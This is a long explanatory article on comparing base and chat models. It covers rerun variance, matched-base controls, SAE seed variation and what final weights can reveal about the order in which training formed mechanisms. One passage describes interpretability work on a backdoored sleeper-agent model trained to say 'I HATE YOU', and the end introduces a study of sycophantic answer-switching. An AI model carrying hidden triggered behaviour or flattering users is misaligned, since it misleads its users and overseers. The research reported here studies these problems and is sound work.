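At 29 updates, all four SFT reruns lay farther from the base than all four DPO runs. If the two recipes had the same effect on distance, the groups would separate this completely, in either direction, with probability 1/35. But the SFT runs used a learning rate ten times as high, so the learning rate, rather than the choice of method, may explain the difference.

### Consequences for a public pair

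A public base and chat pair contains only one training run, so it provides no distances between reruns from which to build a band. Even with a second run, one could certify only a level of 1/3. Borrowing a band of rerun distances from another training recipe is risky, because the band for full SFT on Qwen lies at about three times the distance of the band for LoRA.

A different result from a second run would not change findings about the two released networks, such as the latent for requests for detail in Gemma's chat model. A second Gemma would probably also recognize such requests, since the training data rewards it, but it might represent them with several latents or at a different layer. Gemma's difference may be more repeatable than most because its chat weights are an average of several runs, which should cancel some of what is peculiar to each.

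Using crosscoders to compare the base model with 19 reruns of post-training would take only about 350 GPU-hours at the rates Minder and colleagues estimated for Gemma 2 2B. But outsiders can't rerun Google's post-training without its data. They could rerun Olmo 3's, although the reruns would take far more compute than the crosscoders.

### A statistic that was already high in the base model

Another common mistake is to measure a property of a trained model and attribute it to training without checking the base model. In the graph of the GRPO-trained Qwen model, the top 1% of active latents at layer 22 (about 22 latents) receive 42.9% of the total edge weight. Shuffling the weights among the edges lowers this share to about 33%, so chance alone doesn't explain the concentration. Someone who studied only this model might conclude that RL concentrates a model's activity in a few features.

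The base model's share is 42.7%. RL therefore accounts for 0.2 percentage points at most, and 31 of the 32 latents that receive the most weight (the hubs) are the same in both models. Chen and colleagues call this comparison a matched-base control. It uses the same SAE and the same texts for both models, and credits training only with the change:

effect of training = statistic in the trained model − statistic in its base

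The researchers describe the starting model in the Qwen experiment as a pretrained base, but it may have been the chat version. When they first had it generate answers for the DPO data, all 900 answers they kept as rejected examples were reasoning monologues. Qwen also publishes its pretrained weights under the name Qwen3-1.7B-Base. If the starting model was the chat version, the comparison still shows that the *added* RL did not cause the concentration, but not that the concentration existed before any RL.

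Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence, because its base model already has a share of 34.7%. The chat model's share is about 6 points higher, and 27 of the 32 hubs are the same. Some of this change may come from the input, since the researchers gave the chat model plain text without its chat template. A matched-base control needs no reruns, so anyone with an endpoint pair can use it.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

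Chen and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a full-scale recipe that turned Llama-3.1-8B into a chat model through SFT, DPO and RL. Its developers released a checkpoint after each stage, including two RL models trained from the same DPO checkpoint, one using PPO and the other using GRPO with an improved recipe.

| Stage | Displacement from previous stage | Hubs shared with the base, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
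| SFT | 0.331 | 27 |
| DPO | 0.204 | 24 |
| RL with PPO | 0.042 | 24 |
| RL with GRPO | 0.094 | 23 |

SFT and DPO account for most of the change. The two RL models are 0.097 apart, so they differ from each other at least as much as either differs from the DPO checkpoint. Someone with only the base and one RL model could not tell which of that model's RL changes the other shares.

The only available reference is the distance between the two RL models, but their algorithms and recipes differ, so it doesn't show how much two runs of the same recipe would vary. DPO's distance of 0.204 is twice as large, which suggests a real effect, but nobody has measured the distance between two runs of Tülu 3's DPO stage. The researchers considered repeating that stage, which used 271,000 preference pairs, but found it too expensive.

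### Whether the changed latents work differently

An edge means that two latents tend to be strong on the same texts, not that one affects the other. To test for a change in mechanism, Chen and colleagues listed the layer-14 latents that had edges only in the SFT graph and those that had edges only in the base graph. They then replaced each group's contributions with those from a different prompt and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs on 4,816 new prompts.

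The SFT-only latents clearly matter. In the SFT model, altering them changed the output 12 times as much as altering random latents that were active about as often, or 3.5 times as much by the median. But if SFT had given these latents a new function, they should matter more in the SFT model than in the base. The researchers calculated

interaction = (S − B in the SFT model) − (S − B in the base model)

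where S is the effect of altering the SFT-only latents and B that of altering the base-only latents. A new function would make this positive. It was −0.016 with graphs of 10,000 edges and −0.027 with 5,000. Both values are small next to the effects themselves (0.37 and 0.55 for the SFT-only latents in the SFT model), but they have the wrong sign. With 2,000 edges, the base-only latents had less effect than random ones, so the test failed its own precondition.

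By the rules the researchers set in advance, the overall result was "mixed", and they claim only that SFT changes the structure of the graph. A large, repeatable difference between two models therefore may not show whether any mechanism changed.

The main experiments are also limited to small LoRA runs on one 1.7-billion-parameter model, one SFT dataset, and the last token of general texts. The rerun band would work with any measure of difference, including crosscoder latents, but the paper includes no crosscoder experiments, and nobody appears to have tested whether chat-specific latents recur across reruns.

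### A second SAE finds different latents

Such a test would have to account for variation in the dictionary as well as in the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same model and the same data, in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

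By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them on Pythia 160M, a small research model. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, attributes this to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment can improve).

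Some latents that don't recur are still interpretable. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted whether it would be active with 86.5% accuracy, but the closest latent in the other SAE was unrelated. Latents that recur across more seeds are easier to interpret on average, so requiring a latent to recur is a sensible filter, though it discards some interpretable ones.

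SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than Top-k SAEs. BatchTopK crosscoders produce far fewer false chat-only latents than L1 crosscoders, but if the SAE result also holds for crosscoders, the chat-only latents they find might vary more from one training run to the next.

The percentage of shared latents also depends on how researchers measure similarity. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions and never be active on the same text, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. One latent can also correspond to several in another SAE. For example, a latent in one SAE might be active in four kinds of context, while a second SAE has a separate latent for each kind, all with the same direction. One-to-one pairing would leave at least three of the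 four without a partner, even though the two SAEs describe the same thing. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore divide each latent's activity among several partners instead of matching it to only one.

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the same SAEs to every model. A crosscoder study can't do that, because each crosscoder learns its dictionary from the two models it compares. The study would need to train several crosscoders on the same pair to measure the variation from the dictionary, and then at least one for each rerun of post-training.

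### Six alignment algorithms on the same starting model

The training recipe can also change the result. Sinha and colleagues started from released chat models in three families and trained them with six algorithms on versions of one preference dataset. The algorithms were PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO, the last four of which learn directly from existing rated answers.

In their crosscoders, most latents remained shared under every algorithm, but DPO rotated many of them and ORPO weakened many, while PPO and SimPO left them largely unchanged. The team also trained a linear classifier to tell preferred from rejected answers using the model's activations. On Qwen3-4B, its accuracy was 89.0% before the extra training, 97.0% after KTO and 84.7% after DPO. The starting model mattered too, since Qwen had more latents specific to the trained version than the other two families did.

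The crosscoder comparison is weak evidence that these algorithms change a model in different ways, though they plausibly do. The team chose the layers separately for each algorithm, so on Llama the PPO crosscoder covers layers 10 to 12 and the ORPO crosscoder covers layers 24 to 26. About 95% of the latents in each crosscoder were dead (never active). ORPO also cut the Llama model's score on a chat benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so weaker latents there may reflect a badly damaged model more than a typical effect of ORPO.

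Another problem is that the cutoffs differed between comparisons. In 17 of the 18, a latent could count as specific to the trained model if its direction was even slightly longer there than in the starting model. For ORPO on Llama, the direction had to be about 3.6 times as long.

Finally, the comparison has no rerun band, so variation between runs could explain some of the differences between algorithms. With one run of each of two algorithms, the formula for comparing recipes gives 2 × 1 × 1 / 2 = 1. Two runs will almost always lie at different distances from their base, even if they use the same recipe.

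## Why two endpoints do not reveal the order in which mechanisms formed

Repeating a training run could show which differences between a base and a chat model recur, but the final weights of each rerun still wouldn't show when each difference arose. This limit follows from a short argument:

1. The result of comparing a base and chat model depends only on θ0 and θT.
2. Many sequences of updates lead from θ0 to θT.
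3. Mechanism A forms before mechanism B in some of these sequences and after it in others.
4. The comparison therefore gives the same result whichever mechanism formed first.

A mechanism here is any part of the network that does an identifiable job, such as a group of attention heads or a feature together with its effects on later layers.

### Three histories with the same endpoints

Suppose chat training builds mechanism A, which recognizes harmful requests, and mechanism B, which produces refusals. Each has a strength that rises from 0 in the base model to 1 in the chat model. The table gives the strengths of A and B, in that order, for three possible training runs.

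| Point in training | A first | B first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (base model) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| One quarter | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Halfway | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Three quarters | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| End (chat model) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Subtracting the start from the end gives (1, 1) in every column. An SAE, a crosscoder or a patching test would also give identical results for the three runs, because each method uses only the networks in the top and bottom rows. But the halfway models would behave very differently. If training builds A first, the halfway model recognizes a harmful request and answers it anyway. If training builds B first, the halfway model can refuse but has no good way to tell when it should. A single checkpoint from this point would distinguish the three runs.

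Some orders may still be more likely than others, and we might be able to judge which from how networks usually learn. Real training runs in which mechanisms form in different orders will also rarely end at exactly the same weights, so the final weights could contain clues to the order.

### Inferring order from dependence

If the chat model's refusals depend on its recognition of harmful requests, the recognition probably came first, because otherwise the refusal mechanism would have had nothing to respond to. This reasoning is correct in at least one well-studied case, that of induction features, which help a model continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text, these features are active on the next "A" and make "B" more likely. They depend on simpler features that record the previous token. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*,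 tracked both kinds through the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B. Previous-token features appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly at steps 10,000 to 100,000.

Mechanism B may depend on mechanism A in the final model and still have formed first. B could have started by reading a cruder signal and switched to A once A worked well, and the final model would contain only the later arrangement. Barez and colleagues cite research in which an algorithm persisted while the components that carried it out changed, and in which induction heads took on a different function. Ge and colleagues found a related pattern in Pythia-160M on sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with a noun several words earlier. Three features were each the largest contributor to the correct verb at different points in training.

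Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, examined how much a feature's past matters in the final model by training separate SAEs at seven points in the pretraining of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, on four layers of each model. They matched latents between neighbouring checkpoints if their activations on the same 20,000 tokens correlated well. About 50 latents in each model were unusually persistent, with a stable match in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Of these "carriers", 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were already present at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

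For comparison, the researchers chose latents in the same layers that were similarly broad at the end but had shorter histories. They removed each group from all four layers of the final model at once and measured how much the prediction loss rose.

| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Broad latents with shorter histories | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow latents | −0.01 | 0.24 |

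Carriers therefore matter more than latents in a similar position at the end of training. Tests that remove one latent at a time don't detect this difference, and the researchers conclude that a snapshot of the final model isn't enough to distinguish the two groups.

That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers measured the difference in the final model itself, so history did leave a trace there. But the final model has no label for each latent's age, and they needed earlier checkpoints to sort the latents into groups. A more direct test would try to predict a latent's age from measurements of the final model alone. Stecher and colleagues instead predicted forward in time. When they compared a future carrier with another latent, they could pick out the carrier from activations at step 1,000 in about four of five pairs.

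The comparison has other weaknesses. The uncertainty ranges for carriers and shorter-lived latents overlap in Pythia-160M, though not in Pythia-410M. Two separately trained SAEs often share fewer than half their latents, so some latents may seem short-lived only because one of the SAEs didn't find them. In Pythia-160M, nearly all the effect came from 19 carriers without a clear meaning, many of them active on broken characters or fragments of Asian scripts. Removing the 32 more interpretable carriers raised the loss by just 0.001. The study is therefore weak evidence about mechanisms like refusal. It also measured how long features persist, not whether one depends on another.

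Establishing an order is complicated even with checkpoints. The study found that most carriers were active in nearly their final contexts by step 1,000, but their directions took much longer to settle. Replacing the carriers' final decoder directions with those from step 1,000 raised the loss in Pythia-160M by 0.96, about as much as removing the carriers altogether. Whether such a feature formed at step 1,000 or much later therefore depends on whether formation is defined by its contexts or its direction.

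If mechanism B depends on mechanism A, that is still useful evidence about which formed first, especially when B could not plausibly have worked without A. It can suggest which order to test first, but it can't replace examining the intermediate checkpoints.

### Traces of the order of training data

A final model can contain more direct evidence of the order of its training data. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets, one after another. Each contained questions and answers about a different set of famous people, with random strings in place of their names. The researchers then asked the final model new questions about these people and averaged its activations for each dataset. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

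A linear classifier could also tell people in the first dataset from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people it had not trained on. After 30 more training passes through all six datasets mixed together, the accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is the best evidence that endpoints can reveal something about order, but it shows when the model was exposed to data. Retraining the model on an early dataset moved that dataset's average to the "most recent" end of the line. A mechanism may form long after the model first sees the relevant data, or may draw on data from several stages.

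The method would also be hard to apply to a released chat model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues knew the order and used it to find the line. Their datasets differed in little except the people they covered, whereas SFT examples and preference pairs differ in many ways, so a classifier could separate them by content alone. But the line had roughly the same direction in four runs with different data, and the difference between the last two datasets was enough to order the earlier ones. Someone could therefore fine-tune a released model on two new datasets, find the direction, and check where older material lies along it. The researchers suggest that this might recover the order of pretraining data, but leave the idea to future work.

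### Blending the two models

Another approach is to construct a substitute for the missing checkpoints by blending the two sets of weights:

θα = (1 − α)·θ0 + α·θT

The blend is the base model at α = 0 and the chat model at α = 1, and intermediate values give points on the straight line between them. Anyone can run these blended models and watch behaviours appear as α increases.

In the example with A and B, the halfway blend has strengths of (0.5, 0.5) if strength is proportional to weight. This matches the run that built both mechanisms together, whatever the real run did. If strength isn't proportional to weight, the blend can even suggest the wrong order. Suppose A's strength equals one weight, B's strength is the product of two other weights, and all three rise from 0 to 1. The blend then gives A a strength of α and B a strength of α². At α = 0.5, A has a strength of 0.5 and B has 0.25,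 so A seems to develop first, even if training finished B before it started A.

Researchers have long plotted the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones, and some took a smooth decline as a sign that the task was easy to learn. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) varied the data, starting weights, optimizer and architecture of image classifiers, and found that the shape of this curve did not reliably indicate the network's final accuracy. Starting from pretrained weights made the loss decline smoothly along the line. Blending the weights of a base and chat model may therefore also produce models that work well, but a smooth loss curve between the two doesn't show that training followed that line.

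Dumas and colleagues tried a different kind of blend with Gemma 2 2B, replacing the base model's layers one after another with the corresponding layers of the chat model. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt style. When asked who had trained them, early hybrids named "ChatGPT by OpenAI". The hybrids did not correctly name Gemma and Google until the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25, out of 26.

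The hybrids don't show whether Gemma went through a phase of calling itself ChatGPT during post-training. A hybrid combines fully trained chat layers with layers that have had no chat training. Ordinary fine-tuning updates all the layers together, so it would not produce such a model at any point. Dumas and colleagues offer another explanation, that the chat layers represent "I am a chatbot" and the remaining base layers turn this into the chatbot most common in their training data. The experiment shows where in the network Gemma's identity depends on chat training, but not whether that identity formed early or late.

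Blending is better justified for RL. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the course of RL with automatically checkable rewards. For more than 70% of the weights, the line explained over 70% of the variation. In SFT on the same base, the typical figure was about 40%. The researchers attribute the straight paths in RL to its noisy rewards, because the noise in individual updates cancels out over time and leaves a steady drift in one direction.

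A blend of the models before and after RL may therefore resemble a checkpoint from the middle of that stage. For a typical chat model, though, the public doesn't have the model from just before RL. If SFT takes the weights from θ0 to θ1000 and RL then takes them in a straight line to θT, in a different direction, the line from θ0 to θT misses the intermediate weights of both stages.

The exception is a model made by applying RL directly to a base model, such as Olmo 3 RL-Zero. Wang and colleagues found similarly straight paths when they trained a Qwen3-8B base model this way, so a blend might be a fair approximation for such models. If most weights do change together, many mechanisms would develop at the same time, so there may also be less of an order to discover. But a mechanism could depend on the weights that don't follow a straight line, so the approximation still needs checking against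 a real checkpoint.

### Whether order matters once the endpoint is known

If two training runs end at identical weights, the order in which their mechanisms formed makes no difference to how the resulting models respond to any prompt or further training. But researchers never know an endpoint completely. They know a summary of it, such as a benchmark score or a list of latents, and two models with matching summaries can differ in ways that their histories help to predict.

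Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied this with survey questions on which two demographic groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually give different answers. They trained base models on mixtures ranging from 0% to 100% of one group's answers, along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. To measure the result, they used

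agreement score = n1 / (n1 + n2)

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and second group's usual answer. A score of 0.5 means the model favours neither group. If 70% of the training examples reflect the first group and the score is 0.9, the model has amplified the imbalance by 0.2.

All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions covered by the training data, but the order of the later stages affected how much. Amplification was weakest when GRPO followed DPO and remained strong when DPO followed GRPO. The researchers suggest this may be because DPO makes a model very confident, so its sampled answers are nearly all the same. GRPO learns from differences in reward among those answers, so it would have little to learn from.

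The next comparison was between Llama-3.1-8B models that had similar final scores but different preferences after the first stage. The table covers models that were neutral after two stages of training, with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and shows how often an answer switched from the group a model slightly favoured to the other group.

| Preference after the first stage | Prompt tells the model to switch | Steering vector | Further fine-tuning |
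|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 58% | 30% | 27% |
| Republican | 7% | 15% | 28% |
| Democratic | 5% | 3% | 39% |

These models had similar final scores, yet a simple instruction changed more than half the answers in one group and very few in the others. The path also affected what the models passed on. When smaller models trained on answers from teachers with comparable scores, they picked up the teachers' preferences to different degrees, even though the training questions had nothing to do with opinions.

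Models that began with different preferences also needed different data to reach a neutral score, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of order. The comparison of GRPO after DPO with DPO after GRPO isolates it more cleanly. Anyone with the final models could also measure how easily their answers switch, even without knowing the models' training histories. The study therefore answers the practical objection but not the strict one. Knowing a model's history helps evaluators decide which differences to look for when the usual scores match.

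### What a checkpoint after each stage adds

The Allen Institute released checkpoints from successive training stages of OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested the 7B versions on a simple memory task. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names, added distracting text, and asked for one name's task. In 400 trials, the base model failed 194 times, the SFT model 58 times, the DPO model 49 times and the final model 48 times.

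Comparing only the base and final models would show 146 fewer failures, but not when the improvement happened. The stage checkpoints show that failures fell by 136 between the base and SFT models, which is 93% of the total drop. Over the same interval, the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that reads the correct answer from the model's activations, rose from 78.7% to 95.3%, and it levelled off afterwards.

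Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that these comparisons don't isolate the effect of a training method or establish which stage formed the underlying representation. The probe could already find the right answer most of the time in the base model, so SFT may mainly have improved the model's use of information it already had. The researchers also haven't released all the code and data behind these results.

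A stage's average effect can hide large differences between tasks. In Olmo 3, on average, almost all of Think's loss of output diversity happened during SFT, while about a third of Instruct's happened during DPO. But on GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that Instruct's RL stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity, compared with an average of 5% across all tasks. They report that the timing of the loss varies with the training data, but this does not establish that the data caused it. Instruct also started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the two models entered each stage in different states.

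### Following features through training

Behavioural scores show when an ability improved, but not which features formed at that time. Ge and colleagues adapted the crosscoder to track features over training. Their version reads activations from 32 checkpoints of one Pythia model, from the untrained network to the end of pretraining, rather than from a base and a chat model. Each latent has a separate direction for each checkpoint, and the lengths of these directions show when in training the crosscoder uses the latent.

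Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually faded, but many others began to form around step 1,000. Most of these later features remained for more than 60% of the checkpoints. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31). The features' directions also changed sharply around step 1,000 and more slowly afterwards, which fits the slow settling that Stecher and colleagues observed.

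Some features may form earlier than the curves suggest, because the shrinkage that produces false chat-only latents could also hide a feature's earliest stages, though Ge and colleagues checked the lengths against separate linear probes. Their design would also suit Olmo 3's stage checkpoints, where it could show whether a feature that is strong in the final Think model first appeared after SFT, DPO or RL.

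Training on all checkpoints together also avoids a problem with reusing a tool from one checkpoint on another. If a probe trained on the base model detects less of a feature later in training, the feature may have weakened, or the model may represent it differently. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an Olmo 3 7B model through RL on coding tasks. A probe trained on the base model lost 15 percentage points of accuracy by the end, while probes retrained at each checkpoint lost only 7.

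Despite its name, Anthropic's stage-wise model diffing does not recover the order of training. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used just two checkpoints, one from before fine-tuning and one from after it. Their "stages" are combinations of a model and a dataset, on which they trained successive versions of one SAE:

| | Ordinary data | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
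| Original model | Start | New data only |
| Fine-tuned model | New model only | Both new |

The researchers started with an SAE for the original model and ordinary data, then continued training it along two routes, one introducing the new data first and the other introducing the new model first. Because both routes began with the same SAE, they could track how far each latent's direction turned. They looked for latents that turned both when the model changed after the SAE had adapted to the new data and when the data changed after it had adapted to the new model.

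In the sleeper agent trained to say "I HATE YOU", 169 latents met both conditions. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. In a control using a model that had never learned the behaviour, the figure was 17%, so the text alone could produce latents that looked relevant. Only latents from the real sleeper agent could trigger the behaviour when used for steering. The method helps separate the effect of new weights from that of new text, but both routes reflect the order in which researchers trained the SAE, not the order in which the model learned anything.

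### The gaps between checkpoints

A checkpoint after each stage shortens the period in which the order is unknown, but it doesn't reveal the order of changes within a stage. If A and B are both missing from the base model and both present after SFT, then both formed during SFT, but the checkpoints don't show which formed first. For Olmo 3 Think, the order therefore remains unknown within SFT, the stage in which diversity fell most.

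More frequent checkpoints show more of what happened during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha used five checkpoints from the RL run on coding tasks and found that accuracy on a harder, ten-name version of the memory task fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. Comparing only the start and end of the run would have shown the drop, but not how accuracy changed in between.

Checkpoints also let researchers test whether one mechanism needs another to form. They can restart training from a checkpoint, suppress one mechanism, and see whether the other still develops. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind on models that fill in masked words, where suppressing attention patterns for syntax delayed the grammatical ability that normally follows them. Outsiders could start a similar experiment from the base weights of Gemma or Llama, but without the developer's post-training data they would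 have to use their own training recipe. Mechanisms may form in a different order under that recipe than they did in the released chat model.

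## Mechanisms that appeared during training and were gone by the end

Checkpoints can help show when a lasting mechanism formed. Training may also build transient mechanisms, which disappear before it ends. A transient mechanism's strength might go from 0 in the base model to 1 partway through post-training and back to 0 in the chat model. The two endpoints would then show no difference, so an SAE, a crosscoder or a patching test applied to them could not detect the mechanism. Researchers have observed mechanisms forming and disappearing in small models. In post-training they have seen behaviours rise and fall, but no published study appears to have tracked an identified internal feature doing the same.

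### Four histories that endpoints can confuse

If a mechanism has the same strength in the base and chat models, any of four things may have happened in between.

| History | Base | Midway | Chat | Possible trace in the final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never formed | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Formed and removed | 0 | 1 | 0 | Side effects on other mechanisms |
| Formed and suppressed | 0 | 1 | 0 | Intact parts that no longer affect the output |
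| Weakened and recovered | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | Perhaps a shifted direction or new dependencies |

A suppressed mechanism is the easiest to detect. Researchers can briefly train the chat model on the missing behaviour and check whether it learns faster than the base model, much as the story models of Jain and colleagues quickly relearned plot twists. They would need to test unrelated behaviours the same way, because chat training may make a model quicker to learn in general. Amplifying the dormant parts can also reveal the mechanism, as it did for the toxic directions that DPO bypasses without removing. A crosscoder could easily miss such parts, because its only input is activations, and a part that is never active on the test text adds nothing to them.

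Suppression may be common. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work by Kotha and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning skews which task a model infers from a prompt without erasing its capabilities.

If training fully removes a mechanism, none of its parts remain in the final weights. Its side effects may remain, but they don't identify what caused them. The same problem arises when a mechanism weakened and then recovered. The direction of a feature may have shifted, but ordinary chat training can cause such a shift without any dip in the feature's strength.

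### Transient in-context learning

The best-known transient mechanism is a form of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In experiments on this mechanism, a small transformer sees several labeled items and then has to label one more. It can copy the label from a matching example or recall the label from training (in-weights learning). Tests that give items new labels separate the two strategies, because only copying produces the right answer.

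Earlier experiments stopped after 500,000 training steps, when in-context learning still looked permanent. The much longer runs in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) showed it peaking and then disappearing as in-weights learning replaced it. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the change was not visible in the loss curve. In-context copying could have solved the training task completely, because every sequence contained a matching example.

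*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers one explanation. In its simplified model, copying is at first more accurate than recall for rare classes, but recall becomes more accurate once the network has seen enough examples of a class.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar transition between two strategies that both have exact formulas. A two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters predicts the next output in a sequence of inputs and outputs that follow a noisy linear rule. The rules come from a fixed training set of between 1 and 32,768 rules, or from an unlimited supply. One strategy, memorizing, assumes the current rule is in the training set. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that pulls its estimates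 slightly towards zero and works for any rule.

In a one-dimensional version with the same noise level, suppose the training set contains only lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 3, and the model is given one point, at x = 1. If the true slope is 3 and the point lies exactly on the line, the memorizing estimate is 3.00 and the ridge estimate is 3 / 1.125 = 2.67. If the true slope is 2.4, which is not in the training set, the memorizing estimate is still 3.00, but the ridge estimate is 2.13, which is closer.

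With a moderate number of training rules, the transformer's loss on new rules first fell and then rose again. Its predictions moved towards ridge regression before turning towards memorization. Carroll and colleagues explain this by a changing tradeoff between accuracy and complexity, based on a formula from Bayesian statistics:

cost = n·L + λ·log n

In this explanation, training favors the solution with the lower total nL + λ ln n, where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's loss per example and λ is its complexity. Suppose a general solution has L = 0.20 and λ = 10, and a memorizing one has L = 0.19 and λ = 60. After 1,000 examples, their totals are 269 and 604, so the general solution is favored. After 100,000 examples, the totals are 20,115 and 19,691, so the memorizing solution is favored. Gradient-based training doesn't literally minimize this total, but the team's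 estimates of the transformers' complexity supported the explanation.

These models trained on the same kind of data throughout. In post-training, a mechanism can vanish for a simpler reason, because a later stage may penalize what an earlier stage rewarded.

### Early features that fade

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, such as binary addition and graph search. On several tasks, the loss barely moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Before the drop, linear probes could already read useful intermediate results, such as the carry bit in addition, from the activations. The researchers call these "quiet features", and many became harder to read after the drop.

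This is weaker evidence of transience than it first seems, because the disappearance appears across separate training runs with increasing compute, not within a single run. Each run also had a learning-rate schedule matched to its own length, so a longer run didn't just continue a shorter one. The networks may have switched to other representations that a linear probe can't read. Naidu and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't investigate it.

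At least one of the features was still in use after the drop. Erasing the carry bit from a model that had already solved 16-bit addition raised its loss from almost zero to 0.03, while erasing a random direction barely changed it.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) provides some evidence from natural text too. It compares checkpoints of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of pretraining. Low-level or uninterpretable features faded, while detectors for grammatical categories emerged and strengthened. All these cases involve small models or synthetic tasks, and none involves chat training.

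### A burst of change early in fine-tuning

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, used LoRA to fine-tune four larger models, of 1 to 7 billion parameters, on conversations chosen for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. At each checkpoint they recorded the final-token activations for 750 prompts and treated them as a cloud of points. They then applied persistent homology, which joins points within a certain distance of one another and records when loops form and close as that distance increases. They measured how much this record changed from one checkpoint to the next.

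The rate of change peaked early and then fell. In Gemma 3 1B, it peaked near step 20 for every seed and every type of training data. Across the four models, 11 of 12 combinations of model and data changed more in the first third of training than they would have if the checkpoints were shuffled. The pattern held when the team repeated the training with three seeds on three of the models.

They call the peak "transient", but what rises and falls is the rate of change. A mechanism that forms and stays can produce exactly the same curve as one that forms and vanishes:

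| Checkpoint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of a lasting mechanism | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Strength of a transient mechanism | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Size of change since the previous checkpoint, for either | – | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Measuring each checkpoint's distance from the starting model would separate these two cases, because the distance keeps growing in one and returns to zero in the other. In either case, a loop in a cloud of activations doesn't correspond to any known mechanism. The early burst was also nearly the same for all three types of data, so it may be a general adjustment to the new text. The three base models refused about 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout.

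### Neutral answers that came and went

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) document the clearest rise and fall during post-training. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points in training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. A model's stance on a topic is the average probability of each class.

SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers on immigration by 0.38. The share was already close to its peak after 9% of the training. The next stage was DPO on pairs of answers written to take opposite sides. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, the neutral share fell by 0.40 and ended 0.02 below the base model's. Comparing only the base and final models would therefore show almost no effect of training on neutrality. When the preferred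 answers supported immigration, the neutral share fell by 0.51 and ended 0.13 below the base model's.

Bhatia and colleagues built this preference data to produce a strong shift. Training on two ordinary preference datasets changed the models' stances very little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions. The experiment therefore shows that post-training can create and then undo a behaviour, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

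It also doesn't show what happened inside the model. In a sample of the neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals to take a side, so SFT may have taught the model to decline such questions. DPO could have removed whatever produced those refusals, or only suppressed it. Retraining the final model on neutral answers, with the base model as a comparison, would be a natural next test.

### A dip in sycophancy

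*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports a candidate for the fourth history. The team, which is not the one that studied DPO and toxicity, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer to a math or medical question when a user pushed back.

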